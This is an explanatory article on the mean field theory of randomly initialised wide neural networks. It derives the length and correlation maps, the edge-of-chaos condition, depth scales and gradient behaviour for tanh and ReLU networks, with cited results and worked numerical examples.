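# Mean field theory of wide neural networks: fully connected, residual, convolutional, recurrent and normalised architectures

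## Wide random networks and why averages describe them

The mean field theory of wide neural networks describes how signals pass through a network before training, when its weights are still random. A modern network can have billions of weights, too many to follow individually. But when every layer has many neurons, a few averages over each layer are nearly the same for every random draw of the weights, and simple equations relate these averages from one layer to the next. Researchers use the equations to work out which ways of choosing the random initial weights make a deep network trainable.

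### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer holds $N$ simple units, the neurons, and $N$ is the layer's width. A neuron takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before, multiplies each by a number (a weight), adds up the products, and adds one more number (the bias). The result is the neuron's pre-activation. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ it is

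$$h_i^l = \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^l\,\phi(h_j^{l-1}) + b_i^l .$$

Here $\phi$ is the activation function, which turns a pre-activation into the neuron's output. Without it, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map plus a constant. Common choices in this literature are tanh, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, and ReLU (the rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A network is fully connected if every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before.

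Training changes the weights and biases so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight and bias, and gradient descent moves each of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, organised so that one sweep from the last layer to the first yields all the derivatives. Write $\delta_i^l$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-activation $h_i^l$. Then

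$$\delta_i^l = \phi'(h_i^l)\sum_{j} W_{ji}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1},$$

and the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ij}^l$ is $\delta_i^l\,\phi(h_j^{l-1})$, a backward signal times a forward one.

### Why depth caused trouble

The backward sweep multiplies $\delta$ at every layer. If each layer halves the squared size of $\delta$, fifty layers reduce it by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and the early layers hardly learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If each layer doubles it, the gradient becomes enormous and a single step changes the weights far too much, which is the exploding gradient problem. The review *The Mean-Field View of Deep Learning* traces the analysis of both problems back to Hochreiter in 1991, who studied recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step.

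Networks without recurrence had the same trouble. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) note that nobody seems to have trained deep multi-layer networks successfully before 2006. To find out why the usual random initialisation did so badly, they treated the activation function as roughly linear near zero, with slope 1. Under that assumption, each layer multiplies the variance of the backward signal by $N\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$. The standard method at the time drew weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{N}$, which makes this factor 1/3, so five layers shrink the variance by a factor of 243. The forward signal shrinks at the same rate from input to output. The gradient on a weight is the product of the two signals, so it is about equally small in every layer, and smaller in deeper networks. Their remedy, now known as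 Xavier initialisation, makes the factor 1 by setting the weight variance to $1/N$ when all layers have the same width.

A weight variance of $1/N$ is too small for ReLU networks. ReLU discards the negative half of its inputs, which halves their mean square, so the signal halves at every layer. *On weight initialization in deep neural networks* (2017) puts the resulting signal variance at about $1.6\times10^{-7}$ in layer 22 and $6.3\times10^{-10}$ in layer 30. The calculation was meant to explain an experiment in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), where a 22-layer ReLU network trained from a Xavier initialization but a 30-layer one did not. It does not explain why the 22-layer network could tolerate its smaller loss of signal. Doubling the weight variance to $2/N$ prevents the halving, and the 30-layer network trained with this change. Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*,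 later proved that this variance, 2 divided by the number of inputs to a neuron, keeps the average signal in a deep ReLU network from exploding or vanishing. Although the 30-layer model in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* could be trained, it misclassified 38.6 percent of images, compared with 33.8 percent for a 14-layer model.

### Why the weight variance is divided by the width

All of these recipes divide by $N$ because a pre-activation is a sum of $N$ terms. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variances of these terms add, so the variance of the sum is $N\,\mathrm{Var}(W)$ times the average squared output of the previous layer. With $\mathrm{Var}(W)=1$ and a thousand neurons, a typical pre-activation would be about thirty times as large as a typical output. A tanh neuron would then sit on the flat part of its curve, where $\phi'$ is almost zero and almost no gradient gets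 through. If the weight variance fell much faster than $1/N$, a wide layer would pass on almost no signal.

Mean field theory therefore gives each weight the variance $\sigma_w^2/N$ and each bias the variance $\sigma_b^2$. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) points out that this keeps the input to a neuron of order one at any width. In this notation the old uniform recipe is $\sigma_w^2=1/3$, Xavier initialisation is $\sigma_w^2=1$ and the ReLU recipe is $\sigma_w^2=2$, all usually with $\sigma_b^2=0$. Earlier authors presented these recipes as separate rules of thumb. They lie along one axis of the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, so it is natural to ask what happens in the rest of the plane.

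### Why a wide layer is predictable

Hold the outputs of layer $l-1$ fixed and draw only the weights and biases that lead into layer $l$. Each pre-activation is now a sum of $N$ independent random terms plus a bias. By the central limit theorem such a sum is close to Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) as long as no few terms dominate it, and if the weights and biases are themselves Gaussian it is exactly so. Its mean is zero and its variance is

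$$\sigma_w^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi(h_j^{l-1})^2+\sigma_b^2 .$$

Every neuron has its own weights, so the pre-activations in layer $l$ are independent draws from this one Gaussian.

The variance still contains an average over the neurons of the previous layer, which is also random. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from a distribution approaches the distribution's mean. The $h_j^{l-1}$ are also draws from a Gaussian, with variance $q^{l-1}$. For large $N$, the average of $\phi^2$ therefore depends on $q^{l-1}$ and $\phi$, but not on the individual weights. The length $q$, the mean squared pre-activation in a layer, follows a fixed rule from each layer to the next, called the length map. A similar rule governs the correlation $c$ between the pre-activations of two inputs. Both rules become exact in the mean field limit, where the width goes to infinity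 while the depth stays fixed.

Some randomness remains at ordinary widths. The average of $N$ squared Gaussian numbers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/N}$ times its mean, which is 14 percent at $N=100$ and 4.5 percent at $N=1000$. In simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, Poole and colleagues found that the lengths in individual networks matched the predictions well. Physicists call this property self-averaging: the spread of values across the neurons of one large network matches the spread of a single neuron's value across many random networks. This is why an average over all possible networks can describe a single large one.

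The argument needs some condition on $\phi$. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) assumes that $|\phi(u)|$ grows at most linearly, which is true of tanh and ReLU. It also gives a counterexample, a function that turns a Gaussian input into a Cauchy variable, which has no mean, so the average does not converge to a fixed value. Deeper layers raise a subtler difficulty. At finite width the pre-activations of layer $l-1$ are only approximately independent Gaussian draws, since they all depend on the same random average one layer further back, and this error could in principle affect later layers. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by taking the width of each layer to infinity in turn. Matthews and colleagues let all the widths grow together, which is closer to practice but requires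 a much longer proof.

### Fixed points and stability

Once $q$ in one layer determines $q$ in the next, a deep network amounts to the same function applied over and over. The simplest case is a network with no real activation function, $\phi(h)=h$, for which the rule is

$$q^{l}=\sigma_w^2\,q^{l-1}+\sigma_b^2 .$$

With $\sigma_w^2=0.5$ and $\sigma_b^2=1$, a start from $q=10$ gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.25 in the next five layers, and a start from $q=0$ gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75 in the next three. Both sequences approach 2. This value is a fixed point, $q^*$, because the map leaves it unchanged, and it is stable because nearby values move towards it. With $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, zero is a fixed point, but it is unstable because nearby values move away from it. A start from $q=0.01$ gives 0.02, then 0.04, and more than 10 after ten layers.

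The slope of the map at the fixed point determines which of the two outcomes occurs. A slope of 0.5 halves the distance to $q^*$ in every layer, and a slope of 2 doubles it. The fixed point is stable if the slope is between −1 and 1, and unstable if the slope is outside that range. The map is different for tanh or ReLU, but the same reasoning applies, and much of the theory consists of finding a fixed point and computing the slope there.

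### Gaussian processes and kernels

A network with random weights is a random function, because each draw of the weights gives a different function. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. When its mean is zero, as it is here, the kernel $K(x,x')$, which is the covariance between its values at the inputs $x$ and $x'$, describes it completely. If $K(x,x')$ is nearly as large as $K(x,x)$ and $K(x',x')$, almost every draw of the weights gives nearly the same output for both inputs.

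For the first layer the kernel is easy to write down. With $d$ input numbers and weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/d$, Lee and colleagues give it as

$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}.$$

If two perpendicular inputs have $x\cdot x=x'\cdot x'=d$, and $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.25$, then each has $q=1.25$ and their covariance is 0.25, so $c=0.2$. Their pre-activations correlate because both inputs pass through the same biases. Deeper kernels follow by recursion, and Lee and colleagues note that mean field theorists had already derived exactly this recursion. $K(x,x)$ is the length $q$, and for two inputs of equal length $K(x,x')$ is $q$ times $c$. The same numbers can therefore be used to define a prior distribution over functions and to work out whether a signal survives a hundred layers.

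### Two theories called "mean field"

The name "mean field" comes from physics. Each atom in a magnet acts on many others, which makes an exact calculation impractical. Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss replaced the separate influences on one atom with their average, the mean field, and so reduced a problem about many bodies to a problem about one. Statistical physicists have applied similar methods to neural networks since the 1980s (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*). Poole and colleagues took their method from a 1988 study of chaos in random recurrent networks by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers. In *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016), the "mean-field" approximation replaces each pre-activation with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Matthews and colleagues fairly object that the Gaussian shape follows from width and so needs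 a proof.

A different theory from the same period is also called mean field theory. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, divide the network's output by $N$, treat the neurons as particles, and derive an equation for how their distribution changes during training. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, show that if such a flow starts from a suitable distribution and converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. The theory of signal propagation instead describes the network before its first training step. Glorot and Bengio had already found that simple variance calculations stop being valid once training begins, because the weights are no longer independent of the signals. In their experiments, the shrinking of gradients towards the early layers quickly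 reversed during training.

### The order of events

Radford Neal showed in the mid-1990s that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows, and suggested that deeper networks might do the same. In June 2016 Poole and colleagues derived the rules for length and correlation in deep fully connected networks, and found a boundary between settings where nearby inputs merge and settings where they separate. Within months, Schoenholz and colleagues added equations for gradients and a prediction of how deep a network can be and still train, in a paper that appeared at a conference in 2017. They had no theory yet for convolutional networks or for unbounded activation functions such as ReLU, but they proposed, as a "somewhat bold hypothesis", that the boundary found in fully connected networks would govern a broad class of architectures. Equations followed for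 residual networks in 2017, convolutional and recurrent networks in 2018, and batch normalisation in 2019. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) singles out an initialisation from this work that made it possible to train networks of 10,000 layers without architectural tricks. Meanwhile, according to *Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (2023), Neal's result was extended to deep networks in 2018, and kernels for convolutional and recurrent networks followed in 2019.

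## Fully connected networks: how lengths and angles change from layer to layer

Suppose two inputs enter the same wide random network. In each layer, the pre-activations of each input form a vector of $N$ numbers, and $q$ is the squared length of that vector divided by $N$. If the two vectors have the same length, $c$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The two maps of Poole and colleagues therefore describe how lengths and angles change from layer to layer.

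### The length map

The variance of a pre-activation in layer $l$ depends on the average of $\phi(h_j^{l-1})^2$ over the layer before. Each $h_j^{l-1}$ has the form $\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian number (mean 0, variance 1), so in a wide layer the average over neurons becomes an average over $z$:

$$q^l=\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z\right)^2+\sigma_b^2,\qquad Dz=\frac{dz}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}.$$

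For tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, the new length cannot exceed $\sigma_w^2+\sigma_b^2$, however large the old length was. With biases, it also cannot fall below $\sigma_b^2$. The graph of the new length against the old length rises and gradually flattens. It starts above the diagonal and crosses it once, at a stable fixed point $q^*$.

Without biases, the curve starts at zero. Since $\tanh(h)\approx h$ for small $h$, each layer multiplies a small length by about $\sigma_w^2$. If $\sigma_w<1$, every input shrinks to zero. If $\sigma_w>1$, zero is an unstable fixed point and a second, stable one exists above it, so the network expands small inputs and contracts large ones.

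### The correlation map

Both inputs pass through the same weights and biases, which makes their pre-activations at any one neuron covary. Products of two different weights average to zero, so the covariance at a neuron in layer $l$ is

$$\sigma_w^2\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\phi(h_{j,a}^{l-1})\,\phi(h_{j,b}^{l-1})+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ label the inputs. In a wide layer this average also becomes a Gaussian integral, now over a correlated pair. Two independent standard Gaussians $z_1$ and $z_2$ are enough to build such a pair:

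$$u_1=\sqrt{q}\,z_1,\qquad u_2=\sqrt{q}\left(c\,z_1+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,z_2\right).$$

Both have variance $q$, and their correlation is $c$. Poole and colleagues also give the version for inputs of unequal length, but lengths settle quickly, so they set both to $q^*$ and divide the covariance by it. The result is the correlation map,

$$c^l=\frac{1}{q^*}\left[\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\int\phi(u_1)\,\phi(u_2)\,Dz_1\,Dz_2\right],$$

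with $q=q^*$ and $c=c^{l-1}$ inside $u_1$ and $u_2$.

At $c=1$ the two variables are equal, so the bracket reduces to the length map at $q^*$ and the correlation map returns 1. This must hold because identical inputs give identical pre-activations in every layer. The slope of the correlation map at $c=1$ determines whether nearly identical inputs stay close in later layers.

### The slope at c = 1

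The correlation enters the integral only through $u_2$. Differentiating the integral with respect to $c$ gives

$$\sqrt{q^*}\int Dz_1\,Dz_2\,\phi(u_1)\,\phi'(u_2)\left(z_1-\frac{c}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}\,z_2\right).$$

Integration by parts against a Gaussian replaces a factor $z$ by a derivative: $\int Dz\,z\,F(z)=\int Dz\,F'(z)$. The $z_1$ term then yields two pieces, since both $u_1$ and $u_2$ contain $z_1$. One is $q^*\int\phi'(u_1)\phi'(u_2)$ and the other is $q^*c\int\phi(u_1)\phi''(u_2)$. The $z_2$ term yields the second piece again with a minus sign, so the two cancel. What remains is

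$$\frac{dc^l}{dc^{l-1}}=\sigma_w^2\int Dz_1\,Dz_2\,\phi'(u_1)\,\phi'(u_2),$$

and at $c=1$ this becomes

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\int Dz\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)\right]^2 .$$

The same number, $\chi_1$, measures how much a layer stretches a small disturbance. If we add a small vector $v$ to the pre-activations of layer $l-1$, pre-activation $i$ in layer $l$ changes by $\sum_j W_{ij}^l\,\phi'(h_j^{l-1})\,v_j$. Averaging the square of this change over the weights gives $(\sigma_w^2/N)\sum_j\phi'(h_j^{l-1})^2v_j^2$, and summing over all $N$ neurons in layer $l$ removes the $1/N$. If the direction of $v$ is random and unrelated to $h$, the average of $\phi'^2$ factors out, so the squared length of the disturbance grows by a factor of $\chi_1$ and its length by $\sqrt{\chi_1}$.

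The two meanings agree because the squared distance per neuron between two inputs of length $q^*$ is $2q^*(1-c)$, so a layer that multiplies a small $1-c$ by $\chi_1$ also multiplies the squared distance by $\chi_1$. Small departures of $\chi_1$ from 1 compound quickly. With $\chi_1=1.1$, a hundred layers enlarge a sufficiently small squared distance by a factor of about 14,000, and with $\chi_1=0.9$ they reduce it by a factor of nearly 40,000. Backpropagated gradients grow or shrink by the same factor.

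### The phase diagram for tanh

The condition $\chi_1=1$ defines a curve in the plane of $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ called the edge of chaos. One can trace it by choosing a value of $q^*$, setting $\sigma_w^2$ to 1 divided by the average of $\phi'^2$ at that length, and solving the length map for $\sigma_b^2$, as Caesar (2026) describes in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. For tanh, the curve starts at $\sigma_w^2=1$ with no bias, and both variances increase along it. At $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ it passes through $\sigma_w^2\approx1.761$, where $q^*\approx0.570$, according to Singh and Singh (2026) in *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks*. A larger bias variance affects $\chi_1$ only by raising $q^*$, which moves more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh, so the weights must be larger to keep $\chi_1=1$.

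When $\sigma_b=0.3$ and $\sigma_w$ is small, $c^*=1$ is the only fixed point and it is stable. This is the ordered phase, in which any two inputs end up nearly indistinguishable. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2025) computes the boundary of this phase as $\sigma_w\approx1.396$. Caesar finds that the boundary lies at a slightly larger weight variance when the width is finite. Beyond the boundary, in the chaotic phase, the fixed point at 1 is unstable and a new stable one appears below it. Just past the boundary, $1-c^*$ grows in proportion to how far $\sigma_w$ exceeds its critical value, and $c^*$ keeps falling as $\sigma_w$ increases.

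In the last region that Poole and colleagues describe, at large $\sigma_w$, the weights overwhelm the biases and inputs to a tanh network become almost perpendicular. They give $c^*=0$, but for tanh $c^*$ is slightly positive whenever there are biases. At $c=0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, and the integral vanishes because tanh is odd. The map then returns $\sigma_b^2/q^*$, which is positive, so $c=0$ is not a fixed point. With $\sigma_w=4$ and $\sigma_b=0.3$, the equations give $q^*\approx12.6$ and $c^*\approx0.03$.

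Great depth destroys the information about how similar two inputs were, in the chaotic phase as well as the ordered one. In the ordered phase all inputs end up looking alike. In the chaotic phase all pairs end up equally different, so a pair that starts at $c=0.99$ and a pair that starts at $c=0.2$ both end at the same $c^*$.

Without biases, the intermediate region disappears. Signals shrink to zero below $\sigma_w=1$, and above it $c^*$ is exactly 0. The exception is a pair of inputs $x$ and $-x$, which remain exactly opposite at any depth because, as *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) points out, a tanh network without biases can compute only odd functions.

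### How fast real networks settle

Poole and colleagues simulated 1,000-neuron tanh networks at $\sigma_b=0.3$ and several values of $\sigma_w$, and these also followed the correlation map closely. Lengths often reached their fixed point within about 4 layers, while correlations typically took about 20.

Schoenholz and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the slopes of the two maps. The length map has slope $\chi_1+\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi''\phi$ at $q^*$, and the correlation map has slope $\chi_1$ at $c=1$. For tanh the extra term is always negative, because tanh bends downwards where it is positive and upwards where it is negative, so the length map is flatter. At Singh and Singh's critical values for $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the length map's slope works out at about 0.52, so each layer roughly halves the remaining error in $q$. A small difference between two inputs barely changes, because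 $\chi_1=1$. This justifies treating the length as settled when studying the correlation.

### A circle sent through a random network

Two inputs reveal little about the shape of the function a network computes, so Poole and colleagues also sent in a whole curve. They arranged the first-layer pre-activations in a circle, parameterised by an angle $\theta$, with the radius chosen so that the length was already $q^*$. They passed this circle through three random tanh networks with different $\sigma_w$ and looked at layers 5 and 10. The theory predicts that the circle contracts around a point in the ordered phase. With large weights, the circle became a tangle that spread over many directions of the space, and the correlation between points on it followed the correlation map.

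To measure the tangling, let $g$ be the squared speed per neuron at which the pre-activation vector moves as $\theta$ changes. Let $k$ be the curvature of the curve multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$; curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best at a point. Poole and colleagues derived

$$g^l=\chi_1\,g^{l-1},\qquad (k^l)^2=\frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1^2}+\frac{(k^{l-1})^2}{\chi_1},\qquad \chi_2=\sigma_w^2\int Dz\left[\phi''\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)\right]^2 .$$

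Stretching a curve straightens it, which is why the old curvature appears divided by $\chi_1$. The bend in the activation function adds new curvature through $\chi_2$. In a linear network $\chi_2=0$, so a circle only grows or shrinks (or becomes an ellipse, at finite width).

It is easy to misread the result that "curvature grows exponentially". In the chaotic phase the curvature *at a point* settles to a constant. What grows exponentially is the total turning, the angle through which the direction of the curve swings along its whole length. For a circle this is $2\pi$. Multiplying the two equations shows how it builds up:

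$$g^l(k^l)^2=g^{l-1}(k^{l-1})^2+\frac{3\chi_2}{\chi_1}\,g^{l-1}.$$

The left side is the squared turning per unit of $\theta$, and each layer adds to it an amount proportional to $g$. In the chaotic phase $g$ grows by a factor $\chi_1$ per layer, so the turning also grows exponentially. At $\sigma_w=4$ and $\sigma_b=0.3$, $\chi_1$ is about 2.4, and ten layers make the curve roughly 75 times as long. In the ordered phase the additions shrink toward zero and the total stays bounded.

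At the edge of chaos, $g$ is constant and the turning grows only like the square root of depth. With the critical values for $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, a circle turns about ten times as much after a hundred layers as it did at the start. Singh and Singh find the same pattern in the derivatives of a network with respect to its input. At $\chi_1=1$, the variance of the first derivative stays constant with depth, while that of the second grows linearly. This matters for networks trained to solve differential equations, whose loss can contain second derivatives.

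### Does more curvature mean more expressive power?

Poole and colleagues argue that it does, and that shallow networks cannot match it. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a monotonic, bounded activation function. A neuron's output can move by at most the range of $\phi$ between two changes of direction, so the length of the curve in the hidden layer is at most proportional to the width $N$. After dividing by $\sqrt{N}$, as in the deep result, this bound grows as the square root of the width, whatever the weights. In a chaotic deep network, the length grows exponentially with depth and eventually exceeds the bound. They also tried to fit wavy functions of $\theta$ with linear combinations of the neurons' outputs. Deep random networks could fit high frequencies, while widening a one-layer network to 10,000 neurons did not reduce its error at those frequencies.

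This is good evidence that deep networks can produce complicated functions with few neurons. It is weaker evidence about what shallow networks can compute, because the theorem bounds the curve only in the hidden layer, and a final linear layer with large weights can still stretch it. The result also doesn't show whether the complexity is useful.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, trained ten-layer tanh networks on functions that assign 0 or 1 to each string of seven bits. They started some networks at $\sigma_w=1$ and others far into the chaotic phase, at $\sigma_w=8$, and trained all of them to fit 64 of the 128 possible strings perfectly. When the target function was simple, the chaotic networks made far more errors on the other 64 strings than the networks started at $\sigma_w=1$, and they tended to settle on functions more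 complicated than the target. When the target was very complicated, both kinds did badly. A random network that easily produces complicated functions is a poor starting point if the data have a simple structure, as most data worth learning from probably do.

The exponential growth also depends on the weights being large. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that in ReLU networks with the usual weight variance, $\sigma_w^2=2$, the average length of a curve shrinks slightly with depth, and faster in narrow networks. Earlier work had claimed exponential growth for ReLU networks, partly because a published theorem was missing a factor of 2. Multiplying all the weights and biases of a ReLU network by a constant multiplies the length of the output curve by that constant once per layer, so large enough weights will always make the length grow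 exponentially with depth.

### ReLU by hand

In a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no bias, the activation halves the mean square of the pre-activations and the factor of 2 restores it, so $q^l=q^{l-1}$ and every length is a fixed point. The derivative $\phi'$ is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, so its mean square is 1/2 and $\chi_1=1$.

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) shows that this is the only such setting for ReLU, so its edge of chaos is a single point rather than a curve as for tanh. With smaller weights, the correlations go to 1 exponentially fast, and with larger ones, the lengths diverge. ReLU has no chaotic phase like the one for tanh beyond that point. Without biases, larger weights multiply lengths and covariances by the same factor, so the correlation map does not change.

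To find that map, start from its slope, $2\int\phi'(u_1)\phi'(u_2)$. The integral is the probability that $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both positive. Two Gaussians with correlation $c$ correspond to two directions at an angle $\arccos c$, and the half-planes where each is positive overlap in a wedge of angle $\pi-\arccos c$. The probability is that angle divided by $2\pi$, which makes the slope $1-\arccos(c)/\pi$. Integrating, and using the fact that $c=1$ maps to 1, gives

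$$c^l=c+\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\right),\qquad c=c^{l-1}.$$

Two perpendicular inputs start at $c=0$, and the first three layers raise their correlation to $1/\pi\approx0.318$, then 0.494, then 0.605. The bracket is positive for every $c$ below 1, so the correlation rises in every layer, even though $\chi_1=1$ and each vector keeps its length.

The rise slows down near 1. Write $\rho=1-c$ and let $\alpha=\arccos c$ be the angle between the inputs, which for small $\rho$ is about $\sqrt{2\rho}$. The bracket equals $\sin\alpha-\alpha\cos\alpha$, or about $\alpha^3/3$, so

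$$\rho^l\approx\rho^{l-1}-\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}\left(\rho^{l-1}\right)^{3/2}.$$

It follows that $1/\sqrt{\rho}$ increases by about $\sqrt2/(3\pi)\approx0.15$ per layer. After many layers $1/\sqrt{\rho}\approx\sqrt2\,l/(3\pi)$, and squaring and inverting gives

$$1-c^l\approx\frac{9\pi^2}{2\,l^2}.$$

After a hundred layers the two inputs that began perpendicular have a correlation of about 0.996.

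Smooth activation functions such as tanh merge inputs more slowly than ReLU does at the edge of chaos. The kink in ReLU produces a correction proportional to $\rho^{3/2}$. Hayou and colleagues prove that without a kink the correction is proportional to $\rho^2$, so $1-c$ falls like $1/l$. For tanh at $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the value of $1-c$ is about $6/l$, which leaves a correlation of roughly 0.94 after a hundred layers.

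## Fully connected networks: how deep a signal and a gradient can travel

The slope of a map at its fixed point determines how quickly a deep network loses information about its input. Schoenholz and colleagues converted the slopes of the length map and the correlation map into depths, measured in layers, then tested whether they limit how deep a trainable network can be.

### Two depth scales

Suppose the length in some layer is $q^*+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ small. Every further layer multiplies $\epsilon$ by the slope of the length map, so the error decays like $e^{-l/\xi_q}$ with

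$$\xi_q=-\frac{1}{\ln\left[\chi_1+\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi''\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}z\right)\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}z\right)\right]} .$$

This depth scale is the number of layers over which the error shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The same step works for the correlation. Its error shrinks by the slope of the correlation map at the stable fixed point $c^*$:

$$\chi_{c^*}=\sigma_w^2\int Dz_1\,Dz_2\,\phi'(u_1)\,\phi'(u_2),\qquad \xi_c=-\frac{1}{\ln\chi_{c^*}},$$

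with $c=c^*$ inside $u_2$. In the ordered phase $c^*=1$, so $\chi_{c^*}$ is simply $\chi_1$. If $\chi_1=0.9$, then $\xi_c$ is about 9.5 layers. After six times that depth, 57 layers, the difference $1-c$ between two inputs is down by $e^6$, a factor of about 400. At $\chi_1=0.99$ the depth scale is about 100 layers, and at $\chi_1=1$ it is infinite.

It diverges on the chaotic side too, although the relevant slope there is the one at $c^*$ and not at 1. For a smooth activation function, one layer takes a small difference $\rho=1-c$ to

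$$\chi_1\rho-\kappa\rho^2,\qquad \kappa=\tfrac12\,\sigma_w^2\,q^*\int Dz\left[\phi''\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}z\right)\right]^2 .$$

Just past the edge of chaos, the fixed point is at $\rho=(\chi_1-1)/\kappa$ and the slope there is $2-\chi_1$, so $\chi_1=1.01$ gives almost the same $\xi_c$ as $\chi_1=0.99$.

For tanh, the length map is flatter, so its depth scale $\xi_q$ stays finite on the edge except at one end. At $\sigma_b^2=0.05$ on the edge, the map's slope is 0.52 and $\xi_q$ is about 1.5 layers. At the end where $\sigma_w^2=1$ and $\sigma_b^2=0$, $q^*=0$, so the second term in $\xi_q$ vanishes and both depth scales diverge.

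Schoenholz and colleagues checked the formulas by iterating the two maps from $q=0.8$ and $c=0.6$ at many settings and fitting exponentials to the errors, which agreed well with the predictions. The agreement only confirms the linearisation, since both come from the same equations.

### What an infinite depth scale means

At $\chi_1=1$ the network still loses information, only more slowly than exponentially. Caesar gives the decay from any starting difference $\rho^0$:

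$$\rho^l\approx\frac{\rho^0}{1+\kappa\,\rho^0\,l}.$$

At $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, $\kappa$ is about 0.16, so the correlation between two inputs rises from 0.6 to roughly 0.95 after a hundred layers. With $\chi_1=0.9$, it would be within about 0.00001 of 1 by then.

Since $\kappa$ shrinks along with $q^*$, the loss is slowest near the zero-bias end of the edge. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) shows that at that end the correlation converges to a value that depends on its initial value. The length falls to zero there, but slowly, as $1/(2l)$ for tanh. Everywhere else on the edge, the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1. Without biases and with $\sigma_w^2$ below 1, the limiting correlation also depends on its initial value, but the lengths shrink exponentially and after a few layers are too small for a computer to distinguish from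 zero.

### The backward recursion

The same slope governs gradients. Start from the backpropagation rule for $\delta_i^l$, the derivative of the loss with respect to a pre-activation, and square it:

$$(\delta_i^l)^2=\phi'(h_i^l)^2\sum_{j,k}W_{ji}^{l+1}W_{ki}^{l+1}\,\delta_j^{l+1}\delta_k^{l+1}.$$

Now average over the weights. If the weights are independent of the $\delta^{l+1}$, the terms with $j\neq k$ average to zero and each remaining term contributes $\sigma_w^2/N$ times a squared $\delta$. Writing $\tilde q^l$ for the mean of $(\delta_i^l)^2$ gives

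$$\tilde q^l=\chi_1\,\tilde q^{l+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde q^l=\chi_1^{\,L-l}\,\tilde q^L$$

in a network of $L$ layers. If neighbouring layers differ in width, each step carries an extra factor of $N_{l+1}/N_l$. The gradient on a weight also contains the forward signal, but that signal has a nearly constant size after the first few layers, so weight gradients grow or shrink at the same rate.

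The independence is not exact, because the backward signal $\delta^{l+1}$ contains $\phi'(h^{l+1})$, and $h^{l+1}$ depends on the weights $W^{l+1}$ that multiply it. Schoenholz and colleagues therefore make the gradient independence assumption, which is that backpropagation uses weights drawn independently of those in the forward pass. A later theorem specifies when this assumption gives the right answer. Caesar offers separate support for the recursion. If the gradient starts in a random direction at the output, its squared size follows the same probability distribution as a small squared distance between inputs, in both narrow and wide networks.

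Gradients vanish towards the early layers in the ordered phase, where $\chi_1<1$, and explode in the chaotic phase, where $\chi_1>1$. Over 240 layers, $\chi_1=0.9$ reduces the squared gradient by a factor of about $10^{11}$, and $\chi_1=1.1$ enlarges it nearly $10^{10}$ times. The reason is the same as for signals. A small change to an early weight disturbs the signal, and the later layers damp or amplify that disturbance.

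Gradients thus have their own depth scale, $\xi_\nabla=1/|\ln\chi_1|$. It equals $\xi_c$ in the ordered phase but is shorter in the chaotic phase. At $\sigma_w^2=4$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the equations give $\xi_c\approx7$ layers and $\xi_\nabla\approx3.4$ layers.

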